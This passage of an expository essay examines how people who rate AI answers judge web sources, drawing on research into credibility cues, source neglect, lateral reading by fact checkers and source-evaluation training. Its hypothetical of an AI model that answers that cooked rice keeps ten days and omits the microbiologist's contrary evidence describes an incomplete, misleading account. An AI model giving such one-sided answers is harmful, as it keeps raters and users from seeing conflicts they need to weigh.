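Training could teach this rater to weight the cues perfectly and with complete consistency, which would raise $G$ and $R_s$ to 1 and accuracy to 0.4. As long as $C$ is zero, $r$ can't exceed $R_e$, so no use of those cues can do better.

Outside information can raise accuracy above this ceiling. If the rater also searches for each publisher and $C$ rises to 0.5, accuracy rises to about 0.49, even if the rater still uses the cues as imperfectly as before. If $R_s$ then falls to 0.5 because the rater relies less on the cues, and $C$ stays the same, accuracy rises to about 0.56, because outside information can change the score very little when a rater sticks closely to the cues.

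All these values are invented. Fogg's study and the Stanford assessments give a rough idea of which cues people use, but neither estimated $R_e$, which would have required fact-checking a representative sample of pages. $R_e$ also depends on the sample, and could be fairly high for the first page of search results on a common medical question but close to zero for a collection of lobbyists' websites.

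### Which cues are costly to fake

A cue can only predict reliability if unreliable sources have trouble copying it. Metzger and Flanagin apply this idea from signaling theory to the web, where they say the best signals are hard to fake, expensive to obtain, or backed by law or social convention. An online shop can give itself a badge promising safe shopping, but it has less control over hundreds of customer reviews. In one experiment they cite, reviews affected people's trust in a shop more than its badges or reputation did. This is again evidence about what people rely on, but here they seem to have relied most on the signal that is harder to fake.

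Most of the cues that impressed the Stanford students are easy to produce, since anyone can choose a serious-sounding name, buy a template and write a flattering "About" page. McGrew and colleagues argued in 2017 that naming an author, adding a reference list and removing typos hardly make a site credible, though many checklists include these features. The college professors they observed also examined the references at the bottom of articles.

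Until recently, a few of these cues took time to produce. A clear 3,000-word article with forty references on a narrow subject usually meant that somebody had worked on it for days, and people tend to value things by the effort that seems to have gone into them. A language model can now produce such an article in minutes, so correct spelling, an even tone, sensible headings and length are much weaker evidence about the person behind a page than they used to be. A reference list still has some value if a rater opens the references, but adding one now takes almost no effort.

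The cues that remain hard to fake mostly depend on other people, such as a long public record or recognition from experts who gain nothing by giving it. A rater can't confirm these from the page itself.

### Machine-written pages among the cited sources

AI systems cite many pages that AI probably wrote. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The systems cited 26,266 different web pages and files. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classed 3,056 of those (about 16%) as AI-generated. The share of each system's citations classed as AI-generated ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

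The 16% figure is only as reliable as the detector, Pangram. It correctly classified all 200 human texts written before 2022 and all 200 texts that the researchers generated with recent models. But it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, assuming AI wrote all of the articles. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, and never flagged a human-written one, the true share would be about 23%.

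Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore treat their figure as a lower bound. That seems likely but not certain, because the human texts in the test were all several years old and don't show how often Pangram flags a recent page that a person wrote and an AI model then tidied up. The researchers also searched 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that AI had helped write them and found none, so they had no independent confirmation.

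Allaham and Diakopoulos say that a machine-written page isn't necessarily wrong, and they didn't measure the pages' accuracy. The finding matters to raters mainly because good writing has become a poor guide to who, if anyone, checked the facts. A site's reputation won't often help either, because the 25 most cited domains, which include Wikipedia and several large publishers, accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. The rest came from more than 1,700 less cited sites, many of which a rater will never have heard of.

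### The case for using cues anyway

Metzger and Flanagin argue that rules of thumb can be more than a lazy substitute for thought. People have limited time and attention, and growing evidence suggests that simple rules can work as well as more demanding methods for some kinds of judgment. This requires cues that are valid where people use them, and some are. For example, someone who prefers the Mayo Clinic to an unknown health site because they recognize the name will usually do well.

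Raters have little time to check each source. In the 2026 audit, ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per response. A rater who compared two such responses in 15 minutes, the upper end of the range for Lv and colleagues' raters, would have about 30 seconds per source and no time left to read the responses.

Cues that count against a source deserve more trust than cues in its favor, because a site has little reason to fake evidence against itself. An oil company, for example, gains nothing by labeling an independent article as its own sponsored content. The home page of factually.co, one site in the audit, describes it as an "AI-powered research tool" and states that it isn't perfect. The four systems cited 28 of its pages that Pangram classed as AI-generated. A rater can find the home page disclosure in a few seconds and should give it more weight than the site's design, however clean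 that is.

Bad spelling and ugly design also count against a site, but they are weaker evidence. They usually show that little was spent on the page, but that is also true of the retired food microbiologist's homemade site, which gives correct storage times.

Surface cues can also help a rater decide which sources to spend time on. If an answer's main claim rests on a polished site with an unfamiliar name, checking that site is a better use of two minutes than checking the fifth link to a well-known hospital.

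## Reading what a text says without noticing who says it

Many readers barely look at the source of a text, so its surface cues have little chance to mislead them. Source neglect means taking in what a text says without noticing, using or remembering who says it. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) report in *Judging a text by its author* that people often process source information superficially or ignore it completely, especially on social media.

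Raters can neglect a source at different points. Some fail to notice it, like a rater who opens the Home Food Safety Institute's page on rice and reads the table of storage times without looking at who published it. Others notice the source but don't weigh it, and believe the table just as firmly after learning that a maker of food boxes runs the Institute. Others distrust the table but don't link the source to its claim, so an hour later they remember "ten days" and not where it came from.

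Researchers use eye tracking to check whether readers looked at the source, belief ratings to check whether it affected how much they believed the claim, and memory tests to check whether they remember who said what. If dissociation explains the sleeper effect, readers first connect a claim to its source and later lose that connection.

### The documents model

In 1999, Anne Britt, Charles Perfetti, Jean-François Rouet and a colleague described the mental model that good readers form after reading several texts on one subject. *The Discrepancy-Induced Source Comprehension (D-ISC) Model* (Braasch and Bråten, 2017) summarizes this *documents model*, which has two connected layers. One holds the content, including the points on which the texts agree and conflict. The other has an entry for each document, with whatever the reader knows about its author, date, publisher and purpose. Links connect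 each document to its claims and to the documents it agrees with or contradicts.

Suppose that someone reads three invented pages about how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator:

- the Home Food Safety Institute's table, which lists ten days;
- a local newspaper's article, which also says ten days and credits the Institute;
- a retired food microbiologist's homemade page, which says four days because some bacteria keep growing in the cold.

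In the content layer, a good reader records that the limit is either four days or ten, and the reason given for four. In the source layer, the reader records that the newspaper repeats the Institute and that the microbiologist contradicts both. This shows that "ten days" has one origin, although it appears on two pages. A reader who later learns who runs the Institute can use the links to see which claims to doubt, including the newspaper's.

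Britt and colleagues contrasted this with other ways of remembering the same pages.

| What the reader builds | What the reader remembers about the rice |
|---|---|
| Separate representations | Each page's advice, with no connection between the pages |
| Mush model | "Four to ten days", with no idea who said what |
| Tag-all model | Who said every detail on every page, which takes great mental effort |
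| Documents model | The Institute and a newspaper that copied it say ten days, and a microbiologist says four |

A reader who doesn't remember that "ten days" came from the Institute can't use later news about the Institute to reassess that figure.

### Historians and students read about Lexington

The documents model describes good readers, and the psychologist Sam Wineburg had already shown that able students can fall far short of this ideal. In *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), he asked eight historians and eight high school students to think aloud while reading eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolutionary War. The documents included eyewitness accounts, newspaper articles, a school textbook passage and an excerpt from a historical novel. Historians looked at a document's source before reading the text 98% of the time, compared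 with 31% for students.

Both groups also ranked the documents by trustworthiness. The historians put the textbook last, below the novel. The textbook said that the American militiamen "stood their ground", which contradicted the accounts from both sides. One student with perfect grades put the textbook first because it was "just reporting the facts".

Knowledge of the period doesn't explain the gap very well. The students had strong test scores and had taken four years of history, while some of the historians specialized in other fields, such as medieval or Japanese history. The medievalist could answer only a third of the questions in a short quiz on the Revolution, and two students did better on it than one of the historians. Wineburg thinks the students saw a text as a container of information, while the historians saw it as something a person had written for a purpose.

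General skill at reading may not be enough either. In *Teaching the Mind Good Habits*, Wineburg (2003) describes asking a specialist in 19th-century British literature to read a diary entry about Lexington aloud to a group of scholars. She commented astutely on the old-fashioned language and the signs of social class, but at times she seemed unsure who was narrating. She learned that the writer was a British soldier only when she reached the attribution at the end. The historians in the audience told Wineburg they were shocked.

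That was one professor, and the 1991 study had only 16 participants. The 31% also measures reading order, so it doesn't mean that students missed the source the rest of the time. Most of them read it last, after they had absorbed the text. Raters who read a claim before reaching its link are in the same position.

### What a contradiction changes

Readers without a historian's training do sometimes turn to the source, such as when they notice a contradiction. In 2012, Braasch, Rouet and two colleagues had French undergraduates read two-sentence news stories while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In one version of a story, an art critic said the audience had cheered a new show at the Paris opera, while a lighting technician said half the audience had gone home before the intermission. In another version, the critic said the audience had booed, which was consistent with the technician's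 statement.

After reading the contradictory version, students looked back more often, and for longer, at the words that named the critic and the technician. They also mentioned more sources in their summaries and remembered the sources better. Braasch and colleagues explained this as a two-step process. The second statement automatically brings the first to mind, and readers notice the clash. Because they can't fit both statements into one account of what happened, they then make a deliberate effort to work out who is speaking and why the speakers might disagree.

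Braasch and Bråten also review a follow-up in which American students summarized similar stories. The students mentioned a source in 49% of their summaries when the statements conflicted and in 17% when the statements agreed. Another group, given a surprise memory test after a five-minute word puzzle, recalled at least one source for 51% of the conflicting stories and 24% of the consistent ones. Even when the statements conflicted, then, students couldn't name either source for about half of the stories.

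The conflict in these stories was hard to miss because the two statements stood next to each other, and in the contradictory opera story the second began with "On the contrary". Contradictions between web pages are usually less obvious. Braasch and Bråten give the example of one text in favor of cutting CO2 emissions and another that tells readers not to worry about greenhouse gases. Readers who don't know that CO2 is a greenhouse gas won't see a conflict, so they have no reason to look at the sources.

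### Results across separate texts

Braasch and Bråten also describe a study in which Kammerer and colleagues tested the idea with two web pages about a fictitious nutritional supplement for athletes. One page came from a commercially biased association and the other from an unbiased society. German students whose pages contradicted each other spent longer on the "About us" information and trusted the commercial page less than did students whose pages agreed.

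Schoor, Rouet and Britt (2022), in *Effects of context and discrepancy when reading multiple documents*, object to part of this. When the two pages agreed, the other page supported the commercial one. Students may have trusted the commercial page less when the pages disagreed because it lacked that support, rather than because they had looked harder at its source.

In one experiment, 160 German students wrote short overviews of eight topics, each covered by two texts from different experts. The texts conflicted on half of the topics. Half the students imagined that they were writing for a professor, and the others that they were making notes for their own podcast. The share of overviews that cited a source was higher when the texts conflicted than when they agreed, at 74% compared with 68% for the professor and 78% compared with 70% for the podcast. The computer also logged every page visit.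 Students switched between the texts more often when the texts conflicted, but they didn't spend more time reading them.

Citations did increase, but much less than in the two-sentence stories, partly because these students already cited sources so often. The author's name was on the same screen as the text, so the logs couldn't show whether students looked at it. Both authors were always experts, so the experiment also can't show whether a contradiction helps readers catch a bad source. Schoor and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by List and colleagues that covered several topics and found no effect on the use of sources.

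When students imagined writing for a professor, they pointed out the conflict in 74% of their overviews, compared with 42% for the podcast. People may notice a conflict and leave it out because they don't think the task calls for it.

Readers may also remember the sources without connecting them to each other. Saux, Britt and colleagues (2016), in *Conflicting but close*, gave Argentine students stories. In one, a detective blames a warehouse fire on an electrical fault and a journalist reports the arrest of an arsonist. Students remembered the sources better when the sources contradicted each other. But if they had linked the two while reading, mentioning the detective again at the end of the story should have helped them recognize the journalist, and it didn't. The link appeared only in a later recall test. In the rice example, a reader might likewise remember what the Institute and the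 microbiologist each said but notice the contradiction only when asked.

### Conflicts with the reader's own beliefs

A single text can also clash with what the reader already thinks. In *The WHO Said What?*, a recent eye-tracking experiment, 83 Finnish university students stated their beliefs about controversial topics, then read 76 mock tweets on those topics. They read more slowly and paid more attention to the source when a credible source contradicted their beliefs or when a noncredible source agreed with them.

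The students must have taken in some information about the source early on to notice the mismatch. But they gave the source less attention when everything was as they expected, such as when a trusted organization confirmed what they already believed. A rater who thinks rice keeps for ten days and finds the Institute's name reassuring would have no such mismatch to make them slow down.

Readers who notice a source don't always weigh its credibility. In experiments by Sparks and Rapp, described in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, people read interviews in which an honest or dishonest person described a character as, for example, messy. They then read about that character behaving tidily or messily. The interviewee's honesty made little difference to how people read until the researchers asked them to judge explicitly how the character was likely to behave.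 This is somewhat encouraging for raters, whose job is to make explicit judgments, but less so if their instructions ask only which answer is more helpful.

### Judging the claim or judging the source

According to Marc Stadtler and Rainer Bromme's *content-source integration model* (2014), readers who notice a conflict between two statements may ignore it, reconcile the statements, or accept that different sources hold different views. Some of the American students who summarized the opera story reconciled the statements by deciding that many people had liked the show while others had left early. The story didn't say this, but the explanation let them keep both statements without asking whether the critic or the technician was in a better position to know.

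Readers who accept the conflict still have to decide what to believe. Stadtler and Bromme distinguish judging the claim itself (*first-hand evaluation*) from judging its source (*second-hand evaluation*). A reader who knows how bacteria behave in a refrigerator can assess the microbiologist's reason for saying four days, but other readers have to judge whether the microbiologist or the Institute is more likely to be right. Readers can do this when they have useful information about the sources. In *Readers’ Processing and Use of Source Information* (2019), an experiment on conflicting scientific claims, readers agreed more strongly with the more trustworthy source's claim than a control group did.

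### When ignoring the source makes sense

Keeping track of sources takes effort, which may not be worthwhile when several texts agree or the reader knows the subject. A chemist who reads that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen gains nothing by checking who wrote it. Foy, LoCasto and colleagues (2016) argue that readers are likely to accept highly plausible claims whatever the source, and that a credible source mainly helps when a claim seems less plausible. Paying less attention to the sources of plausible claims is sensible as long as claims that seem plausible are usually true.

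Knowing the subject protects readers less than one might expect, though. Braasch and Bråten cite several experiments in which people read false statements that contradicted what they already knew, then repeated them when answering general knowledge questions. First-hand evaluation works only if readers do it, and people reading for the gist of a text may not.

Agreement between texts is good evidence when the texts are independent, as Goldman's argument about experts showed, but a reader can't tell whether they are independent without looking at who wrote them. In another experiment that Braasch and Bråten review, American students read about whether social media harms or benefits society. Some arguments appeared in several texts by different authors, and others in only one. Students remembered more of the repeated arguments but were worse at saying which source each had come from. They would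 have needed to remember the sources to tell three independent reports from one report and two copies.

### When the answer has already settled the conflict

An AI model that reads the three pages about rice might answer, "Cooked rice keeps for up to ten days," and link to the Institute and the newspaper. Someone who read all three pages would see the microbiologist's objection and have a reason to compare the sources. The rater sees only a confident statement and two links that support it, because the model left out the objection that might have prompted them to check who was speaking.

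The experiments on readers are only indirect evidence that raters will neglect sources more in this situation, because none of them gave participants an AI model's answer with links. The social media experiment comes closest, but its participants read separate texts rather than a summary that already combined them.

When raters compare two answers and one says ten days while the other says four, the conflict should prompt at least some of them to check the sources. If both answers rely on the Institute and say ten days, only raters who already doubt the figure have a similar reason to check. Raters will therefore probably miss bad sources most often when the two answers agree with each other and with what the raters already believe. Researchers could test this by putting the same unreliable source into pairs of answers that agree and pairs that conflict, then counting how often raters notice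 that it is unreliable.

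## Reading a site or leaving it to check who is behind it

A rater who remembers to check who published a web page usually learns only what the publisher says about itself, because the people described on an "About" page usually wrote it. The historians who read documents about the Battle of Lexington had an easier task, because each document came with an honest attribution.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched historians and professional fact checkers judge real websites. They chose historians because historians evaluate sources for a living, and fact checkers because they do the same work mostly on a screen.

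### How the study worked

The 45 participants were 10 historians with doctorates and university posts, 10 fact checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organizations, and 25 first-year students at Stanford. Each worked through six tasks in about 45 minutes, and the paper reports three of them. Participants used live websites, could follow any link or search for anything, and thought aloud while the researchers recorded the screen. The researchers repeatedly told them to do what they would normally do, and allowed five minutes per website because people rarely spend longer on one.

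The researchers wrote a scoring rubric for each task. Two coders tried the rubrics on about a quarter of the data and agreed 92% of the time. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.90.

### Two organizations of pediatricians

In the first task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organization of pediatricians, with 64,000 members, and publishes the journal *Pediatrics*. The American College of Pediatricians, with an estimated 200 to 500 members, is a socially conservative group that split from the Academy in 2002 because the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples.

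The College's article advised schools to teach respect in general and not to build programs around particular groups of students. The Academy's article described a symposium on stigma, with talks on weight, race, income and sexual orientation.

Coders gave two points for a specific, correct and warranted description of a site, one for a vague description, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as that the two organizations were equally trustworthy. On the College's site, fact checkers averaged 2.0, historians 0.7 and students 0.16. On the Academy's site, the averages were 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4. Every fact checker called the Academy's site more reliable. Five historians wouldn't commit to either site, and 60% of the students preferred the College's.

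One fact checker, Checker C, left the College's article after eight seconds and searched for the organization's name. He read its Wikipedia entry, which described the split and linked to a newspaper story and to criticism from two civil rights groups. When he returned to the article, he paused at the advice that schools should not single out any group. He took this to refer to students more likely to be bullied, such as gay students, and said he would never have known that from the article alone. On average, fact checkers left the page after 32 seconds. Two historians and nine students never left it.

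Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references. One said that citations to professional journals "definitely" strengthened the impression that the site was genuine. Six of the article's ten references were to refereed journals. The others were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and the Alliance Defense Fund, a conservative Christian legal group. The historians' published comments are about how respectable the references looked, not whether the cited papers supported the article. Many students praised the headings, bullet points or lack of advertisements.

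### Tracing minimumwage.com to its backers

The second task used minimumwage.com, a site from Stanford's earlier assessments. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, and the public relations firm Berman and Company is behind both. Participants who hadn't reached the institute's website after five minutes got a hint that someone else was paying for minimumwage.com, and up to three more minutes to find out who. Coders scored participants from 0 to 4, with 4 for identifying the firm.

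| Result | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before the hint | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Average time to find the institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Traced the site to the firm or its owner | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to do so, if they did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Fewer historians and students would probably have traced the site without the hint, which six historians and four-fifths of the students needed. One student spent two minutes playing with an interactive map of state minimum wages.

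Checker A took just over two minutes:

1. She looked at the article for six seconds and clicked on "About", where she found the institute's name.
2. She opened the institute's own site in a new tab. After reading its description of itself as a nonprofit research organization, she called it "profoundly not helpful".
3. A little over half a minute into the task, she opened another tab and searched for the institute's name. She skipped the first four results and chose SourceWatch, a wiki run by a progressive watchdog group, which listed the institute as one of several front groups created by a public relations firm.
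4. SourceWatch quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence that it had an office there. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the text for the institute's name to confirm the claim.
5. She concluded that the institute wasn't a legitimate organization, and only then went back to minimumwage.com.

Lateral reading is named for the browser tabs that people open side by side when they leave a site to check who is behind it. In *vertical reading*, people stay on the site and move up and down the page. Checker A hardly read the article, but she checked SourceWatch's claim against another source.

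Even lateral reading takes too long to do for every citation. At the fact checkers' average pace, a rater would need about 50 minutes to check every source in an average ChatGPT response from the 2026 audit.

Historian K shows that leaving the site isn't enough. About a minute into the task, she opened a new tab and searched for "minimum wage.com", with a space in the name and no other words. The whole first page of results came from the organization she was trying to investigate. She added "conservative?" and got another useless page, so she went back to the site and tried to judge its research.

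Wineburg and McGrew say Historian K should have put the name in quotation marks and added a word such as "funding" to her search. Her choice of name may have mattered too. She searched for the site's name, which brought up the site's own pages, while Checker A searched for the institute, which other people had written about.

### Click restraint

The third task was to find out who paid the legal costs of more than $1 million when nine students sued California over its teacher tenure laws. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded the group Students Matter. This time the student participants were fastest, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds, compared with about two minutes for the historians and slightly longer for the fact checkers.

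The fact checkers were slower partly because they read the search results before clicking any. Wineburg and McGrew call this *click restraint*. Checker D spent nearly 20 seconds on the results page. She skipped the first three results, which all had ties to Students Matter, and a site created by a teachers' union, then opened Wikipedia and three news stories. She found Welch's name on Wikipedia after 50 seconds and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*. One student found the name on the union's site in 34 seconds and accepted it without commenting on who ran the site.

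Both had the right answer, but the rubric gave only 1 point out of 4 for a correct name from a questionable source. Confirming the name with at least one established source and one other earned 4 points. Fact checkers averaged 3.6, historians 2.4 and students 2.3, so part of that gap reflects how carefully people checked rather than how often they were right. Checker D's extra 16 seconds would have changed her answer only if the union's site had been wrong.

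### The College's reply

The College responded in November 2017 with *Commentary on a Stanford University Study Criticizing University Students and Doctorate Historians*. Its primary author was Den Trumbull, a pediatrician who had also written the bullying article. He called the fact checkers "opinion checkers" because they barely read the article and relied on what others said about the College online, including critics such as the Southern Poverty Law Center. He argued that the historians and students spent longer on the text, and that 80% of the students and half of the historians found the College at least as trustworthy as the Academy. He thought real fact-checking meant examining the text and its references.

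Trumbull also accused the researchers of bias, pointing to phrases such as "virulently anti-gay", and noted that the working paper had not been peer-reviewed. *Teachers College Record* later published a version with the same main findings, *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (McGrew and Wineburg, 2019).

His main objection can be made stronger. The researchers asked how trustworthy each site was as a source of information about bullying, but they scored people on how well they described the organizations. They didn't systematically check the articles' statements about bullying. Looking up an organization is the quickest way to learn how to describe it, so people who did that were almost bound to score well. Someone who weighed both articles carefully and found them equally reliable on bullying would have scored zero.

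The scoring for minimumwage.com had the same problem. Participants got full marks for naming the public relations firm and nothing for working out whether the article was right about wages in Denmark. The coders' high agreement shows that they applied the rubrics consistently, but it doesn't show that the rubrics measured reliability.

Wineburg and McGrew cite a study in which more than 80% of LGBT students reported verbal harassment. The study is evidence about who gets bullied, not about which programs reduce bullying. A small group with unpopular views could be right about which programs work.

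Trumbull is less convincing when he says the College's supporters studied the content. The student comments in the paper are mostly about the layout, the official-sounding name and the article's scientific appearance. Checker C, however, did go back to the text and noticed something he had missed. The criticism he had just read may have made him too ready to see a hidden meaning there.

People who leave a site can find facts as well as opinions, such as the College's size and the reason it split from the Academy. They may also find specific complaints about accuracy. For example, Francis Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that the College had taken language from his book out of context. His complaint is evidence about the College's reliability, though one complaint doesn't show how often the College gets things wrong.

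### Whether an outsider can judge the content

Trumbull's alternative is hard to carry out. He cites a 2016 article as confirming that the two most effective anti-bullying programs don't single out particular groups. To decide how much the article proves, a rater would have to know whether its methods were sound and what other studies of such programs had found.

Chinn, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Designing learning environments to promote competent lay engagement with science*, argue that laypeople can't evaluate scientific evidence on their own. They lack the statistical and technical knowledge to judge a study's methods and the background to interpret its results. If a chemical causes liver cancer in rats, for instance, specialists judge the risk to people partly from how similar rat and human livers are. Laypeople also can't put together all the relevant studies, which may number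 in the thousands, so they can't tell when someone has picked only the ones that suit their argument.

*Science literacy in the twenty-first century* (2024) gives an example of a bad argument that most readers couldn't fault. It concludes that N-95 masks are useless against the virus that causes COVID-19, because the virus particles are commonly about 0.1 micrometers across and the holes in the masks are commonly 5 micrometers or more. The argument fails because the virus travels in much larger droplets, and because the particles move randomly and so are likely to hit the mask's fibers. Someone who learned science only at school would have no reason to suspect this. A careful reader might even find the argument more convincing than someone who skimmed it would.

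Osborne, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Science Education in an Age of Misinformation*, want schools to teach people to be "competent outsiders", who judge whether a scientific source deserves trust without trying to redo the science. Their decision tree starts with whether the source has a conflict of interest. If it has none, people should ask whether it has relevant expertise, and then whether experts agree. They recommend Wikipedia, the websites of major scientific institutions and long-established news media for checking this. Wineburg co-wrote the report, so it isn't independent support for lateral reading.

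The first step, checking for a conflict of interest, seems too strict. Osborne and colleagues say that much of the information from a source with such a conflict is worth no more than a paid advertisement. A rater who followed this would mostly dismiss what a drug company's scientist says, even about how the drug is absorbed. The last step, checking for scientific consensus, helps only when experts have studied the question, so it can't help a rater confirm what a particular school board decided last week.

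Osborne and colleagues also warn that reputation can mislead through *informational cascades*, in which people adopt an opinion because everyone around them seems to hold it. Lateral reading has the same weakness, since ten pages that criticize a site may all repeat the same critic's claims.

Others give the content a larger role. In *Is it Plausible*, Herrick, Sinatra and Lombardi (2023) say that students need to evaluate how sources connect to claims, and that it helps to reconsider how plausible the competing claims are. They want students to treat their judgments of plausibility as tentative. This could prompt a rater to look again at an odd claim from a respected source. It would not help much with the argument about masks, which sounds plausible, unless the rater also considered why specialists might disagree.

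Raters need to judge both the source and its content, and how they do so depends on the claim. Suppose an answer says that the College opposes bullying programs aimed at particular groups. The College's own site is an excellent source for that claim, and a rater can confirm it by reading the page. If the answer says that such programs don't work, the page can still show that the College thinks so, but the rater has to look elsewhere to check whether there is good reason to believe it.

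### Other evidence on skilled checkers

Wineburg told Stanford News, in *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*, that the participants were "the opposite of a random sample", because the researchers had looked for people they expected to be good at judging websites. In the paper, Wineburg and McGrew accept that small samples exaggerate differences and that different websites might have produced different results.

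Some of the comparisons are weak. All ten fact checkers and six of the ten historians traced minimumwage.com to the firm, but if the two groups were equally skilled, chance would still produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. Chance would much less often produce the gaps in average scores on that task and on the College's site (p = 0.003 for each). Two historians also worked much like the fact checkers on both website tasks.

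The tasks suited the fact checkers' training. In the tenure task, one historian spent nearly three minutes reading the original court filing, which never mentioned Welch. Starting with the filing would be sensible for someone writing a history of the case.

The website tasks also provide little evidence about false rejections. The one clearly well-established source was the Academy, whose standing is easy to confirm with a search. Neither task included a page like the retired food microbiologist's homemade one, which is accurate but that few people would have written about. The fact checkers might have rejected such a page for lack of outside support.

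Later research complicates the contrast between fact checkers and historians. *Internet or Archive* (McGrew) compared the same three kinds of people as they researched a contentious historical claim, and identified successful approaches among historians as well as fact checkers. Its participants may be the same people as in the 2017 paper, since the sessions for that paper included an unreported search on a historical question. *Emerging and established readers’ cognitive and metacognitive strategies during online evaluation* (Corrigan and Forzani, 2025) found that experts monitored their own thinking more than less experienced readers did and relied more on corroboration, which included checking claims against what they already knew. The experts therefore judged some of the content themselves.

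Not all journalists show Checker D's restraint with search results. For *Searching, Selecting, and Verifying*, de Haan recorded the screens of 47 Dutch student journalists and interviewed 12 experienced editors and reporters. The search engine's ranking strongly influenced how they searched, but they also ran background checks on websites and compared sources.

Professional fact checkers also do much more than find out who runs a site. In *Decoding Correction Strategies*, Cazzamatta (2025) identified 17 debunking techniques in 3,154 articles by 23 fact-checking organizations in Europe and Latin America. Published articles show how fact checkers support a verdict, but not necessarily what they did in the first minute of checking.

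People can also misread what they find after leaving a site. In *Measuring what matters*, ninth-graders investigated a website that receives money from the fossil fuel industry and argues that people aren't responsible for climate change. Some looked the site up elsewhere and still judged it credible, because engineers worked for the organization or because large companies such as Exxon Mobil funded it.

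## Can people be taught to check sources?

In *Measuring what matters*, 8 of one teacher's 109 students tried to look outside a climate website when judging it before five lessons on lateral reading, and 67 did afterwards. But some students who had taken the lessons learned that Exxon Mobil funded the site and still trusted it. A developer who trains raters needs them to judge sources better, so extra searching is useful only if it leads to that.

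### The average effect of training

Fendt and colleagues pooled 64 controlled studies of training in source evaluation, with 17,120 participants and 246 measured effects. Some studies taught lateral reading, while others taught people to compare several documents, to read like historians, or to ask who wrote a text and why. Half the studies had teenage participants, and the median training lasted 90 minutes.

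The average effect was 0.42 on a scale called Hedges' $g$, which lets researchers combine tests with different scoring. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

$$g = \frac{\text{average score of trained people} - \text{average score of untrained people}}{\text{standard deviation of scores within the groups}}$$

If untrained people average 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 20, a $g$ of 0.42 means that trained people average about 58. The typical trained person would score higher than about 66% of untrained people.

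Fendt and colleagues estimate the average effect fairly precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.49, but the effect of any one course is much less certain. The true effect in a new study of this kind would probably fall within their 95% prediction interval, which runs from −0.33 to 1.17. On the invented test, that means between 7 points worse than no training and 23 points better. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 14% of them would be below zero.

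Lateral reading had the largest average effect of the four approaches, at 0.55, but the evidence that it works better than the others is weak. The difference between lateral reading and the other three combined had a p-value of 0.093, which is significant at the researchers' 10% threshold but not at the usual 5%.

University graduates gained the most, with an average effect of 0.78, though that average is based on only six effects. If it is accurate, training would be especially useful to developers who hire raters with degrees.

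### Searching improves more than judging

The studies measured several kinds of skill, and training didn't improve them all equally.

| What the test measured | Average effect ($g$) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about sources and how to check them | 0.52 | 38 |
| Search behavior | 0.51 | 49 |
| Reasoning about sources and content | 0.42 | 82 |
| Judging which sources are credible | 0.29 | 77 |

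An effect of 0.51 means that the typical trained person searches better than about 70% of untrained people. The effect on judging credibility, the skill a rater's score depends on, is 0.29, which puts the typical trained person ahead of only 61%. Different studies measured different skills, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the studies. But one would also expect a gap if searching is easier to learn than interpreting the results.

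The gap also makes the 0.55 figure for lateral reading harder to interpret, because that figure combines all four kinds of outcome. Lateral reading courses teach people to search, so a test that gives credit for searching will make the courses look more effective than a test of people's verdicts on sources would.

### Results that may be missing

Averages like these are too high if researchers tend to publish results from courses that worked and leave out the ones that didn't. Fendt and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened much, but one of their own checks suggests otherwise.

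The check, called a *z-curve*, uses the strength of the significant results to estimate what share of all the tests researchers ran would have come out significant. If many of those results only just reached significance, the tests that produced them probably had a low chance of reaching it, and many similar tests must have missed it. The estimate was 16%, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 32%, whereas 51% of the reported results were significant.

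A gap of this kind usually means that non-significant results went unreported. About 125 of the 246 reported effects were significant. If those were 16% of all the effects researchers tested, they tested about 780 and left about 535 unreported. Even at 32%, the top of the range, about 145 would be unreported. A team can também leave results out of a published study, by measuring several outcomes and reporting the ones that improved, or by trying several analyses and keeping the best, so the gap doesn't require hundreds of unpublished studies.

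Some evidence supports Fendt and colleagues. When researchers don't publish disappointing results, small published studies tend to report larger effects than big ones, because an effect must be large to be significant in a small sample. A plot of the effects showed no clear sign of this pattern, and a formal test for it wasn't significant. Another method lowered the average effect only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.36. The 16% figure is also less certain than its range suggests, because it is an extrapolation and many of the effects come from the same studies.

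Still, the two ranges are far apart, since the range for the reported share is 45% to 57%. The researchers list the z-curve among the methods that showed no sign of bias, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. Training probably helps, because the same analysis predicts that 69% of the significant results would be significant again in an exact repeat. But the true average is probably below 0.42, though it isn't clear by how much.

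### Five individual trials

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared two groups of students in an urban midwestern school district. One group's teachers gave lessons on lateral reading in a required government course, while the other group took the usual course. *Lateral reading: College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course* (Breakstone, Smith, Connors and colleagues, 2021) describes similar lessons added to an online nutrition course.

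*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) examines a college civics course. Students learned to look for trusted coverage of a claim, find the original version of a photo or story, investigate the source, and restart the search if they got stuck.

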